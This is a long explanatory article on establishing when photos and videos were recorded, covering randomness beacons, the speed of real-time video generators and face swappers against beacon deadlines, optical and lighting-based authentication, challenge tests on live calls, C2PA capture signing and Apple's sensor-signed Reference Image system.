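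drand spreads the trust over many operators. They call themselves the League of Entropy and include Cloudflare and several universities. Each holds a share of one secret key, and a sufficiently large group of them can jointly sign the number of the current round, from which the software derives the random value. The signature comes out the same whichever members take part, so an operator cannot steer it by staying silent. The League had 23 machines in the network in October 2023, according to drand's *We are thrilled to announce the General Availability* (2023), which introduced a faster service called quicknet. That service publishes a value every three seconds, as future-drand's *future drand*, the documentation for a software library built on it, explains. The older service takes 30 seconds.

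Quicknet's values depend only on the round number and the shared key, so if enough members pooled their shares, they could compute every future value without any visible sign. The key also relies on elliptic curves, though not the 256-bit type that Valsorda suspects is broken. If the newly disclosed weakness extends to drand's curves, an attacker might predict Quicknet's values without help from any member.

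Bitcoin has no central operator who could be bribed. A new block's hash is unpredictable because finding a valid block takes the combined effort of a worldwide network of computers. The computer that finds a block knows its hash first and could hold it back, but would risk losing the reward to a competitor. The larger drawback is that new blocks are infrequent. There is only about a one-in-ten chance that one will appear during a 60-second video, while NIST publishes one new pulse in that time and quicknet publishes 20 values. Bitcoin can therefore show that a video is from a particular evening, but it can't make a forger respond to new values every few seconds.

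These three services run on different schedules, so they don't fit the two-beacon procedure that Kelsey and colleagues describe, which assumes a shared schedule. A recording can instead respond to each service separately. If quicknet sets the lighting every three seconds and NIST's beacon chooses one gesture a minute, a forger who has corrupted one service still has to deal with the other. In a newer quantum beacon, NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder derive 512-bit values from measurements of entangled photons, and a shared record lets several organisations trace each step of the processing.

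### What someone with an ordinary camera can do

Bennett expected police interviews, surgery and formal negotiations to use the full apparatus, which gives a window of a few seconds, or less over a radio link. For everyone else he proposed a version called TBA-Lite, which uses whatever is available and gives a window of minutes or hours.

In this version, a live television broadcast replaces the beacon. The person filming turns the set so that its light falls on the scene or reflects off objects in it. They use the light rather than the sound because a forger could easily replace the soundtrack. A willing subject can instead respond to the programme, for instance by applauding when their team scores. The person filming then quickly posts copies of the recording to several news organisations, or sends out a hash. Live sport was a good choice in 2003 and is still unpredictable. However, television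 light on a wall is a much simpler effect than a laser scan.

A recording of a large event doesn't need a beacon to show that it was made after a certain time. For example, nobody knows in advance which buildings an earthquake will bring down, but this is widely known soon afterwards. If a video shows the right buildings collapsed and existed within an hour of the earthquake, the earthquake sets the earliest time it could have been made.

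The witness to the arrest has a modest version of this. Suppose police records show the officers arriving at 6:10 pm, other bystanders' videos show the same people standing in the same places, and she posted her video at 6:25. A forger would have had 15 minutes to fake it. For a 60-second video, the forger's condition then requires a speed of only about one fifteenth of real time, ignoring his delays. If she had waited three hours, he would need only one 180th, and after a full day, one 1,440th. The delays matter somewhat here, because someone who has just seen an arrest needs a few minutes to decide what to fake. Bennett still thought a one-day window was well worth having, but he was writing when a convincing fake took skilled work.

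She could narrow the window by letting the beacon control the camera. She can't shine a laser at the officers or ask them to clap. Lamps with a coded flicker, which a team at Cornell has since built, would not help on a daylit street because nobody can put a code into sunlight, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Secret Light*. But the second camera in the 1998 patent needs no cooperation from anyone in the scene, and many phones have more than one lens on the back. An app could film the arrest steadily through one lens and magnify part of the view through the other. A new value from quicknet every three seconds would determine which part to magnify, and the app could send out a hash after each change. A forger would then have a few seconds for each segment, and would need a convincing close-up of whichever shop sign, face or number plate the beacon picked.

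## Whether a forger can now render fast enough

A forger who renders at 0.4 times real time can meet the three-second deadline in the earlier example, even with half a second of other delays. In 1998 nobody had a machine that could produce a convincing street scene at that speed. Several published systems are now faster than that, though mostly at low resolution.

### Speeds measured in 2026

Many video generators are still much too slow. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a range of them on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, at about 832 by 480 pixels (480p). Wan2.2 took 118 seconds to make one clip, and HunyuanVideo 1.5 took 26 minutes. Both generate the whole clip at once, so a forger cannot give them a new beacon value halfway through.

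*Autoregressive* models make a few frames at a time, building each batch on earlier frames, so they can take new instructions while generating a video. Chou and colleagues found that the fastest existing model spent only 30% of its running time generating the picture. It spent the rest converting compressed data into pixels and updating a store of information about earlier frames. They replaced the software for both jobs with much faster networks. Their smaller model produces its next four frames 36 milliseconds after a new input, on one B200 chip. A larger model with better pictures takes 45 milliseconds on eight chips. Four frames last 133 milliseconds in ordinary 30-frame video, so the larger model runs at about three times real time.

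At that speed a one-second segment takes 0.36 seconds to render, or about 0.9 seconds with the forger's delays. An honest camera needs a full second just to film it. Suppose the camera then takes *s* seconds to send its hash. A deadline can let the camera through and keep the forger out only if

*l* + *d*/*r* > *d* + *s*, which is the same as *l* − *s* > *d*(1 − 1/*r*).

If the forger's delays are 0.3 seconds longer than the camera's and *r* is 3, the segments must be shorter than 0.45 seconds. The beacon would have to change the scene more than twice a second, but quicknet publishes a value every three seconds.

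With segments this short, a generator's frame rate is a poor guide to whether a forger can render fast enough. Chou and colleagues give the example of a model that makes 30 frames in one batch every second. It runs at 30 frames per second, but a forger using it could not show any effect of the beacon's value until a second after the value was released.

Those timings are for videos made from a typed description, but a forger also has to make the picture respond to the beacon. Chou and colleagues sped up two models that accept other kinds of input, using eight chips for each. LingBot starts from a photograph, which could be one of the real street, and lets the user steer the camera. Its smaller version now responds in 52 milliseconds instead of 842. RealWonder, which takes simulated physics as input, responds in 51 milliseconds instead of 1,141. On a single RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card,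 *ABot-World-0* (2026) reports interactive video at 720p and up to 16 frames per second, with a delay of 1.2 seconds.

### Acting out the response

A forger can alter live footage instead of generating the whole scene. Two friends can act out the arrest in a car park and respond to the beacon live, while software turns them into the officer and the man. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that edits video as it arrives, taking in eight frames at a time and returning them 226 milliseconds later at 720p. It keeps up with 30 frames per second on one B200. The user types what should change, and the developers trained the model to preserve everything else, including the motion, so when the actor raises his left hand in response to the beacon, the man in the fake raises his too.

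The quality of JoyAI-Video-Edit is close to that of slower commercial editors. On a five-point scale, an automatic judge gave it 3.60, compared with 3.64 for Kling-3.0 Omni, which works on complete clips. Human judges preferred Kling's version 56% of the time. In a separate test on one-minute videos, JoyAI-Video-Edit scored lowest at replacing backgrounds (2.49), which the forger in the car park needs to do, so he would do better to act on the real street.

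Cheaper hardware is nearly as fast. *SANA-Streaming* (2026) reports live editing at 24 frames per second on an RTX 5090, although Xiao and colleagues measured only 14.5 with the public version.

Replacing just a face takes less computing. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamingSwap, a system that regenerates only the area around the face. It reaches 21 frames per second on an RTX 4090, an older desktop card, with a delay of 1.78 seconds. InSwapper, a widely used tool that treats each frame separately, has a delay of 0.05 seconds. In the paper's tests, InSwapper's results were a closer likeness but looked less realistic.

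The table shows the estimated time each system would take to deliver a fake one-second segment after the beacon publishes its value. All the times include the half-second of other delays. For software that alters live video, they also include the second in which the actors perform.

| System | Method | Hardware | Time for one second of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, timed by Chou and colleagues | Generates a complete clip | One B200 | About 118 s |
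| Larger model by Chou and colleagues | Generates a few frames at a time | Eight B200s | 0.9 s |
| *ABot-World-0* | Generates a scene the user can steer | One RTX 5090 | About 3.5 s |
| JoyAI-Video-Edit by Xiao and colleagues | Alters live video | One B200 | 1.7 s |
| StreamingSwap by Luo and colleagues | Replaces a face in live video | One RTX 4090 | At least 3.3 s |
| InSwapper, timed by Luo and colleagues | Replaces a face in live video | One RTX 4090 | 1.6 s |

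The two systems that narrowly miss the three-second deadline each run on one desktop card. Over a fast connection, a verifier could cut the deadline to 1.5 seconds. That would exclude the live editors, because they have to wait for the actors, but not the larger model by Chou and colleagues.

### Beads, bubbles and stripes

*Proof of posteriority*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, anticipated this problem. Its author imagines a customer who wants to prove that a rental car was undamaged when they returned it. Since a forger can edit a random hash onto footage of a blank sheet of paper, the author proposes to "overload the simulation" by working the hash into the scene so tightly that computing the result takes longer than filming it. The customer could write the hash on a transparent sheet and keep spinning it in front of the lens, or film through a tank of glittery water in which rising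 bubbles encode the hash. A string of clear and mirrored beads could also spell out the hash while being shaken. The simplest suggestion is to bob the camera up and down in a coded pattern.

The author argues that no app could do this alone. If software can easily add the random value to finished footage, a forger can run the same software. The value has to be added in the physical world, where reflections form on their own.

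Bobbing the camera no longer proves that footage is real. *Back to Pixels* (2026) tested generators on 100 random camera paths made of pauses, turns and jerks lasting two to five frames. Its new model scored 0.95 for following the turns. A rival that accepts a camera position only once every four frames scored 0.70, because it smeared the short turns over neighbouring frames. On one B200 GPU, the new model responds in 34 milliseconds and runs faster than real time.

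Beads are harder to fake, though the author concedes that a mathematical shortcut might make the reflections easy to compute, or that a camera might not pick up the finest ones. The verifier knows the order of the beads from the hash, but he doesn't know the exact position of every bead, lamp and passer-by, so he can't calculate what the reflections should look like. Reflections protect a recording only to the extent that somebody can check them, so the forger needs the right bead order but only plausible reflections.

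Qing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Moiré Video Authentication*, built an object that is easy to check. A plastic sheet of fine ridges, one millimetre thick, lies on printed stripes with slightly different spacing. Together they show broad bands that slide when the object or the camera moves. For sideways movement, the bands shift by

Δφ = 2π*g*Δ*u* / (*pf*),

where Δφ is the change in their phase (their position within one cycle), Δ*u* is how far the object moves in the picture after a correction for camera rotation, *g* is the gap between the layers, *p* is the spacing of the printed stripes and *f* is the camera's focal length. The last three stay constant during a recording. The verifier only has to test whether the bands and the object move in proportion, and doesn't need to know how far away the camera was.

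In real videos the correlation averaged 0.87. Three leading generators could not produce recognisable bands from a text prompt, so the researchers gave them a real first frame. They threw out 229 of the 321 results as obviously broken, and the remaining 92 averaged 0.57. The scores overlap (standard deviations 0.14 and 0.21), so a single clip that scores 0.75 could be real or generated.

To check their method, Qing and colleagues made videos in Blender, a 3D program that traces rays of light. These averaged 0.99, higher than real footage, and the researchers warn that future generators might simulate the optics. A forger can already draw the striped badge with ordinary graphics software, using the equation above, and paste it into a generated scene. The researchers acknowledge that a face swap also passes if it leaves the badge alone.

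Fine detail over a long recording is probably still easier to film than to simulate. A 4K phone frame has about 21 times as many pixels as a 480p one, and if the witness hashes the original file rather than a compressed upload, the forger has to generate all of them. Resolution alone won't stop forgers for long, since *Ultra Flash* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) already generates high-resolution video in real time. But the added detail also has to stay the same when the second lens magnifies the same shop sign 40 seconds later, and Chou and colleagues list long-term consistency among the things they still need to improve. The laser in the 1998 patent should be hard to fake for a similar reason, because the beam's shape depends on the surface it hits, and the shape it makes on a car-park wall would be wrong for a shopfront. None of these teams tested its software against a laser or zoom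 driven by a beacon.

### Codes hidden in the light

Fast rendering is less useful to a forger who doesn't know what to render. The flickering lamps from Cornell rely on this. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) vary the brightness of each lamp by tiny pseudo-random amounts, in a pattern only the verifier knows. People in the room notice at most a slight flicker, like that of some fluorescent lights.

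Suppose a lamp has power *P*, a spot in the scene sends a fraction *k* of its light to the camera, and the camera adds random noise *n*(*t*). With a code *c*(*t*) in the lamp, the spot's brightness in the video is

*y*(*t*) = (*P* + *c*(*t*))*k* + *n*(*t*).

The verifier multiplies a pixel's brightness in each frame by that frame's code value and averages the results over many frames. The code averages zero and is independent of the noise, so the *Pk* term and the noise both shrink towards zero, leaving *k* times a known constant. Repeating this for every pixel gives a picture of the scene as that lamp alone would light it.

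The researchers altered a recording of a lecture hall by changing the slide and adding a surveillance camera to the back wall. Neither reflected any coded light, so both stood out in the recovered picture. The code also shows when each moment was recorded, so the sequence jumped when the researchers cut out a word. In a staged interview, they used the code to show that a misleading edit had taken its answers from a sound check recorded before the questions.

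The venue controls the lamps and anybody can film with any camera, which suits a press conference but not an arrest. The venue also holds the code, so the public has to trust it to check videos honestly. If it publishes the code, anyone can add it to a new fake. Timestamps could solve this. The venue would publish the code's hash before the event and the code itself an hour afterwards, and verifiers would accept only recordings timestamped before the code came out. A dishonest venue could still give the code to a forger early.

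A forger could also work out the code from a genuine recording. With a single lamp, averaging thousands of pixels on a bright wall should remove most of the noise and reveal the flicker. Michael and colleagues tried some basic attacks of this kind, and argue that even a forger who knows the codes has to make a plausible picture for each lamp as well as a plausible video. That will become easier as generators get better at relighting scenes. A live editor, however, might erase the code. The model by Xiao and colleagues compresses eight frames into one block, which would probably destroy a faint flicker that changes from frame to frame, and a video of a coded room would look suspicious without its code.

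*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriLight, a system that makes the light depend on what the speaker does. During the speech, VeriLight condenses the speaker's face and its movements into short hashes. It then projects these near the speaker as light changes too faint to see, according to Columbia Technology Ventures' *Light-based signature platform for deepfake prevention*. Every recording of the speech therefore contains a description of the speaker's face. If somebody later swaps the face or changes the lip movements, the description no longer matches the video. On their project page, Schwartz and colleagues show VeriLight flagging a face swap throughout a video.

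VeriLight protects only the speaker's face, so a forger could still change the crowd or the slides. The organiser also runs the equipment and could leave it switched off to be able to deny a remark later.

Bennett wanted people being recorded in a police interview to be able to check his voice-controlled lamp themselves, by watching it respond to what they were saying. He also suggested mixing in a live radio broadcast as a beacon. The broadcast sets a lower bound on when the footage was made, but it contains no secret. A forger hears it at the same moment as the people in the room, so the forger's rendering speed matters again.

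### Challenges on a live call

On a video call, the person who doubts the caller can set the challenge and watch the response, so nobody needs a beacon. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking suspicious callers to perform tasks that live deepfakes do badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) applied the idea to cloned voices and added checks that the caller had performed the task and that the voice belonged to the same person before and during it, since an impostor might briefly switch off the fake. Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, display a pattern on the caller's screen and look for its reflection in the caller's eyes. They evaluated this only in simulations. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) describes a test for smartphone calls that took under five seconds and was more than 95% accurate.

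*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested such challenges against two current face-swapping tools. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 72 of them with somebody else's face. In each session, they held still for two seconds, then made five to nine random gestures, such as turning the head or covering the mouth. The detector had not been trained on fakes from either tool. Its AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the gestures. The complete system let through two of the 72 attacks and wrongly rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions.

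Covering part of the face did not help against FaceFusion, one of the tools. The AUC fell from 0.910 when people held still to 0.840 when they covered part of the face. The drop is probably due to a FaceFusion setting that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, but Firc and colleagues didn't repeat the test with that setting off. Anyone who relies on a fixed list of gestures has to retest it whenever the tools change.

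The attackers also took about a second longer to complete each gesture. But FaceFusion was running a version of InSwapper, which had a delay of 0.05 seconds in the tests by Luo and colleagues, so most of the extra time came from somewhere else, such as the software that feeds the fake into the call. An attacker could probably reduce that delay. Honest users needed 3.1 seconds per gesture, which is long enough to hide a small delay.

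All of these attacks had a person behind the fake face. *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) generates the whole conversation partner, including sound, at 640 by 368 pixels and 25 frames per second. It responds in about 200 milliseconds, or about 550 with an allowance for network delay. It is unclear how it would handle an unexpected request to cover one eye.

A successful challenge convinces only the person who set it, unless it came from a beacon, because someone who later watches a recording of the call can't otherwise tell whether the challenge was a surprise.

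### Old brackets and new ones

A commenter on *Proof of posteriority* expected rendering to eventually become faster than real time, so that the scheme would not be able to certify videos as "non-AI" for long. Rendering at 480p is now faster than real time, but brackets from before it reached that speed are still as strong as they were.

The date when rendering became fast enough to forge new recordings depends on the length of the window. For a few seconds of video, it was around 2025. Chou and colleagues also timed Self-Forcing, a model from that year, which makes 12 frames in about 0.72 seconds on a B200. A one-second segment would take three batches, or 2.7 seconds including the forger's delays, which just meets the three-second deadline. The model works from typed descriptions, so an elaborate beacon effect would have stayed hard to forge for longer. A swapped face would have been feasible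 earlier.

The longer the gap between an event and the posting of its video, the earlier forgers became able to render a fake within it. The witness to the arrest posted her video 15 minutes after the officers arrived. Wan2.2 makes clips of about five seconds, so a 60-second fake needs 12 of them. One B200 would take 24 minutes to render them, and two sharing the work would take 12. Rendering speed therefore no longer rules out a forgery in her case. A later stamp can't change that, because anyone who examines the video in 2040 will know that such machines existed in 2026.

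She can still argue that a forger would not have known in time what to fake. The same commenter made this point about the period when rendering was slow. To publish at 6:25, a forger had to know by then which officers had come, what the man was wearing and where the bystanders stood. A stranger could hardly have known all that, but a friend of the officer, standing across the street, could have.

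People who record important events now may still be able to make lasting brackets if they use the beacon-driven second lens described earlier and keep the full-resolution original. An examiner in 2040 will have to ask whether the live generators of 2026 could have produced all of that footage in time.

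## How cameras sign what they record

A camera makes a capture signature by signing each picture as it takes it, using a secret key that exists only inside the camera. A forger without the key cannot produce the signature, however fast they can render. The signature is only as reliable as the camera's protection of the key, and of the picture before it is signed. Google, Sony, Nikon and Leica follow the C2PA standard and sign at the end of the camera's processing. Since September 2026, Apple has signed inside the image sensor.

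Most of these products sign photographs and not video, so suppose that the witness also took a still of the arrest.

### One photograph through a C2PA phone

When a phone takes a photo, light falls on its image sensor, a grid of millions of tiny light meters. Each sits under a red, green or blue filter and records a single brightness value. Software on the phone's main processor then estimates the two missing colours at every point (*demosaicing*), corrects for the lens, usually merges several exposures, reduces noise and compresses the result into a JPEG file. Signing begins only after these steps.

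The camera app writes a *C2PA manifest*, the signed record that apps and websites show to users as Content Credentials. It has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The *assertions* are statements about the picture, the *claim* ties them together, and the *claim signature* is a digital signature over the claim. Every manifest needs at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, called the *hard binding*, holds a hash of the file, so the manifest stops matching if anyone changes the picture. The manifest usually sits inside the JPEG, and a file can't contain its own hash, so the hash covers every byte except the manifest itself.

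The secret key stays in a protected part of the phone's hardware. The app sends that hardware a hash of the claim and gets a signature back, but it cannot read the key. It then adds the certificate for that key. If the phone is online, the app also gets a token from a time-stamping authority and stores it in the manifest.

On Friday a journalist opens the photograph in a checking tool, which goes through these steps:

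1. It hashes the file without the manifest and compares the result with the hard binding.
2. It hashes each assertion and compares the results with the claim.
3. It tests the claim signature with the public key in the certificate.
4. It looks for the authority that issued the certificate on C2PA's list of trusted ones.
5. It checks that the signature dates from before the certificate expired, and that the authority had not revoked the certificate.

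Step 1 fails if somebody has cropped the picture, and step 4 fails if a forger issued the certificate. If every step succeeds, an approved product signed exactly this file.

Step 5 is the reason for the timestamp. If the certificate expires in June 2027 and the case comes to court in 2029, then without a timestamp the tool can't determine whether the camera signed before the certificate expired, so it treats the manifest as invalid. A camera that was offline can add the timestamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid at that point.

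The timestamp shows only the latest time a photograph could have been taken, so the viewer has to rely on the camera's clock for the time of capture. If the owner sets that clock a year ahead and fetches a timestamp promptly, the two will contradict each other, because the timestamp will be earlier than the recorded time of capture. If the owner sets the clock a year back, the record will look the same as one from a camera that spent a year offline before fetching a timestamp.

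### Assurance levels and the Pixel

Those steps would give the same result whether the key was in a tamper-resistant chip or an ordinary file on a laptop. C2PA's conformance programme is partly meant to distinguish these cases. A manufacturer signs a legal agreement, submits evidence about its product and, if it passes, appears on a public list.

The programme groups its security requirements into assurance levels. The requirements cover the signing key, the software environment, and the picture and its assertions while the device creates and moves them. C2PA specifies the security properties a product must have, and the manufacturer chooses how to achieve them. Before issuing a certificate, the certification authority considers the product's design and the current state of its security. It then records the assurance level in the certificate, so a newsroom or a court can take it into account.

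Google announced in September 2025 that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest level then defined. The phone creates its signing keys in the Titan M2, a security chip separate from the main processor, and has to prove this to Google's certification authority before it gets a certificate. Each key signs only one picture, so no shared certificate connects two photographs from the same phone. For pictures taken offline, the phone acts as its own time-stamping authority, using a clock in protected hardware that doesn't follow the time the user sets.

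Even with these protections, the picture still passes through the phone's imaging software between the sensor and the Titan chip, and the key signs whatever comes out. Level 2 therefore means that a forger would have to defeat a well-defended phone, but it doesn't assure the journalist that the pixels are the ones the sensor recorded.

### Stills, and a little video

Leica's M11-P, released in 2023, was the first camera sold with built-in C2PA signing, and it has a dedicated chip for it. Nikon added signing to its Z6III with a software update in August 2025. Photographers got a certificate from Nikon's online service and loaded it onto the camera, but Nikon suspended the service within weeks because of a security flaw.

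Sony charges photographers $24.99 a year for a licence that makes a supported camera sign every still it takes, according to its sales page, *Camera Authenticity Solution*. The photographer can then upload a picture, choose most of what the resulting report discloses, and share the report as a link. The camera also records evidence of depth, to show that it was pointing at a real scene and not a screen. Sony warns that a report does not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

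The service would not have covered the witness's 60 seconds of video, because as of December 2026 it handled only JPEG and raw stills. Google launched the Pixel feature for photographs, and Apple's system also produces stills. Sony runs a separate service for news organisations, and in 2025 it announced video support there for a handful of cameras, including the PXW-Z300 camcorder. A television crew at the arrest could therefore have had signed footage, but a bystander with a phone would probably have needed a special app. One such app is ProofMode, which grew out of work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that builds privacy software. It handles video, but like any app it receives the footage only after the phone's own software has processed it.

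The C2PA format supports devices that can't hold a whole recording in memory by including ways to hash a large file piece by piece.

### Apple's digital negative

In its paper on Apple Reference Image, Apple (2026) objects to signing a picture at the end of processing. An attacker could feed false pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take over the operating system and alter the picture before the app signs it. Either way, a false picture would get a genuine signature. Signing the sensor's raw data avoids both attacks, but people can't view raw data, and software that turns it into a picture produces a different file, which the signature doesn't match. In Apple's system, the phone therefore makes a signed *digital negative*, and a data centre later develops it into a viewable picture.

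The feature works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The user switches it on in the settings and then selects Reference mode in the Camera app. The sensor restarts through a *secure boot*, which checks that it is running only approved software. It then signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and its own software cannot modify the data. The phone's operating system receives the data already signed, so any later change would break the signature.

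Sam Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key when it first starts up on the factory line. The sensor never releases the secret half of the key, and Apple certifies only the public half. Gregory works at WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

The Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security chip, signs a few facts about a photograph that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *«Apple Reference Image»*, for the Swiss site macprime, that Apple links the keys of the sensor and the Secure Enclave in a device record, so a later check can confirm that both signatures came from the same phone. Without that link, somebody could combine a genuine picture from one iPhone with false zoom data from another.

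The phone saves the negative next to the ordinary photograph, which the user can edit as usual. The negative can stay there indefinitely.

### Two tokens and a photograph

Apple uses signed tokens from its time-stamping service instead of relying on the phone's clock. The phone requests a token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. Nobody without the service's key could have made that token in advance, so it sets a lower bound on the time, as a beacon value does. After taking a picture, the phone requests a second token, which sets the upper bound.

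Apple and Gregory differ slightly on the order of the steps. Apple writes that both timestamps are "embedded and signed with the sensor data". In Gregory's account, the sensor signs the pixels together with the lower bound before anything leaves the hardware, the Secure Enclave signs the additional data, and the upper bound comes shortly afterwards.

The time bounds work only in Gregory's order. The sensor's own signature has to cover the first token. If the phone merely attached that token later, it would prove as little as a block hash pasted into a video's description field. The second token doesn't exist yet when the sensor signs, so the sensor's signature can't cover it. Instead, the time-stamping service has to sign a hash of what the sensor produced. Apple's sentence is still accurate if another signature, presumably the Secure Enclave's, later covers the whole bundle, but Apple doesn't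 name the chip.

Suppose the phone receives a token at 14:00, the witness takes her photograph at 14:09, and the second token arrives at 14:10. The sensor's signature covers the 14:00 token, so the sensor signed after 14:00. The 14:10 token covers the sensor's signed data, so that data existed by 14:10. A verifier can tell that the sensor signed at some point in those ten minutes, but not that it signed at 14:09.

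Someone who controls the phone's software can only widen this window. Using an older token makes the lower bound earlier, and delaying the second request makes the upper bound later. Either way, the window still includes the moment when the sensor signed.

The usual width depends on how regularly tokens arrive. If they came exactly every 15 minutes, a photograph taken at a random moment would carry a token 7.5 minutes old on average. With irregular gaps the average age is higher, because more photographs fall into the long ones. For gaps of length *X*, the average age is E[*X*²]/(2E[*X*]), where E means the average. If half the gaps last 5 minutes and half last 25, the average gap is still 15 minutes, but the average age is 325/30, or about 10.8 minutes.

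When a phone is offline, the window can grow to hours. If a phone gets its last token at 09:00 and reconnects at 20:00, every picture taken in between has an 11-hour window. According to Rechsteiner, if the lower token can't be verified, Apple uses 31 March 2026 instead, because the feature didn't exist before then.

A ten-minute window would be enough for the arrest. The officers arrived at 6:10 pm on Tuesday, so a reference image with a window from 6:05 to 6:15 would rebut the claim that the witness had posted a picture of an older arrest. It would also rule out a picture made on Wednesday to match other bystanders' posts, as long as the sensor works as Apple says.

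### Developing the picture

If the witness wants a picture to show others, her phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple data-centre machines designed so that even Apple cannot see the data they process. The software there checks the signatures and confirms that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong together. A neural network then scores how closely the data match the physical characteristics of real sensor output. Next, the software demosaics the data, fits the brightness range to what a screen can display, and compresses the result. Apple's signing service then signs the picture.

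Outsiders can check some of this. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's statement that experts can examine the software that develops the negatives, and Rechsteiner adds that Apple enters each production version in a tamper-evident public log. But Apple keeps the workings of the scoring network private, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing them would help attackers. If one sensor's photographs drift too far from what the hardware should physically produce, Apple can revoke all of them. An honest photographer with a damaged sensor would therefore depend on a judgement she cannot examine.

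Revocation can also apply to a single photograph. The viewer's device stores lists of revoked reference images and checks them itself.

The final signature combines two methods, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87. Apple chose ML-DSA-87 to withstand quantum computers, and neither method uses the 256-bit elliptic curves that Valsorda suspects are weak. The C2PA standard permits several signature methods, including one that uses such a curve. If Valsorda is right, owners of C2PA photographs signed that way should timestamp them again now, for the same reason that owners of old timestamps should renew them.

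Extending this design to video would be hard, because the phone has to upload everything the sensor recorded. A 4K frame has about 8.3 million pixels, which at 12 bits each makes 12.4 megabytes. At 30 frames per second, the witness's 60 seconds would come to about 22 gigabytes. Sending that at 100 megabits per second would take half an hour, and the data centre would then have to develop 1,800 frames. A phone maker would probably have to compress the video before signing it, which means trusting whatever does the compressing.

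### What the window dates

Apple's bounds work like Bennett's, except that the random value in the 1998 design steers a laser across the scene, while Apple's token stays inside the electronics and doesn't change what the camera sees. The bounds therefore show when the signature was made, and only the sensor connects the signature to light that arrived at the same moment.

This changes which forger is dangerous. A forger whose generator runs at ten times real time could probably fake many of the beacon effects that Bennett suggested for ordinary cameras, but without a key he can't sign Apple's token. A forger with a slow computer and a key extracted from a sensor can spend a week on a picture of the arrest, wait for Tuesday evening's token, and sign within a second. His fake gets a valid window only a few minutes wide. The week of preparation would not have helped against Bennett's laser,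 because he couldn't have known the pattern in advance.

The upper bound holds against both forgers. As long as the time-stamping service is honest, even a picture signed with a stolen key must have existed when the second token arrived.

Apple's sensor requires the same kind of trust as the sealed module in the 1998 patent. The module was the fallback for recorders with no connection, and it looks better now than it did then, because fast generators have removed much of the advantage of the version Bennett and his co-inventors preferred.

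Almost everything in Apple's system depends on Apple, including the chips, factory records, tokens and final signature. The witness can get an independent upper bound by sending a hash of the negative to OpenTimestamps or another authority. She can't get an independent lower bound this way, because only the sensor can include a value in what it signs. A phone maker could make one possible by letting the user add a public beacon's value to the data the sensor signs. If the phone also used that value to determine what a second lens magnifies, a forger would need both the key and a fast enough generator.

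### Apple's case against C2PA

Besides objecting that signing happens too late, Apple argues that a C2PA record can fail at any point in the chain of edits without the viewer being able to tell, that the record can tie a photograph to a public identity, and that earlier systems took the time from the device's operating system.

Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted Apple's paper in a post on his security blog, *Apple's Verified Photography System*, and a reader replied that Apple could have done all of this with C2PA and gained the benefits of an open standard. C2PA's document, written a year before Apple's paper, supports that view. It separates the specification, which defines what a record contains and how tools check it, from the products that implement it. Nothing it describes would stop a manufacturer from signing in the sensor, developing the picture in a data centre and putting the result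 in a manifest that other companies' tools could read. The complaint about late signing applies to the cameras now on sale, and a better camera could fix the problem while still following the standard.

The point about undetectable failures is partly right. When a C2PA program adds a record to an edited picture, it validates the earlier records and notes the result, which exposes tampering by outsiders but not an approved program that misreports its own edits. A viewer of a reference image has much the same problem. If somebody tricked a sensor into signing a false picture and the data centre accepted it, the viewer would see a valid Apple signature until Apple revoked the picture. Apple has cut the number of parties that can fail, but everybody has to rely on the one that remains.

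Apple's argument about time is stronger. C2PA's timestamps give only an upper bound on when footage was recorded. The Pixel's protected clock answers the complaint about the operating system, but it is still inside the device the police doubt, whereas Apple's tokens come from outside the phone.

The complaint about identity applies only to some cameras. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone who learns that the witness took one of them can attribute the rest to her. The Pixel prevents this by using each certificate only once. C2PA also doesn't require photographers to give their names.

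Gregory, who has worked on C2PA's guiding principles and its study of possible harms, praises Google for adopting the standard in the Pixel. He also calls Apple's capture method the "most reliable yet seen" for ensuring that a photograph shows reality.

### Who can trace a photograph

All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from one phone. Schneier mistakenly wrote that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, and a reader pointed out that Apple's paper states the opposite.

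Apple protects the photographer at other points too. The phone requests time tokens through Oblivious HTTP, which uses a relay that knows the phone's internet address but can't read the request. The time-stamping service can then read the request without learning the address. The viewer's own device does the final revocation check, so nobody finds out which photograph the viewer is looking at.

The negative can reveal much more. Another of Schneier's readers quoted Apple's support pages, which warn that an undeveloped negative may reveal the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. If the witness sent a newspaper the negative, it might identify her phone and show a neighbour she had deliberately left out of the shot. She should develop it first and send only the result.

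Apple itself can also connect photographs to a sensor. So that it can revoke every picture from one sensor, its revocation service keeps a private record of photo identifiers and sensors, though not of the images. The paper promises that "an outside observer" cannot link two pictures, but a government that forced Apple to open the record could presumably trace a published photograph to the sensor and then, through the factory records, to a particular phone. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers challenged the anonymity guarantee because it depends on Apple's cloud. One of Schneier's readers worried instead that somebody could have a journalist's phone declared compromised to discredit all the pictures it had taken.

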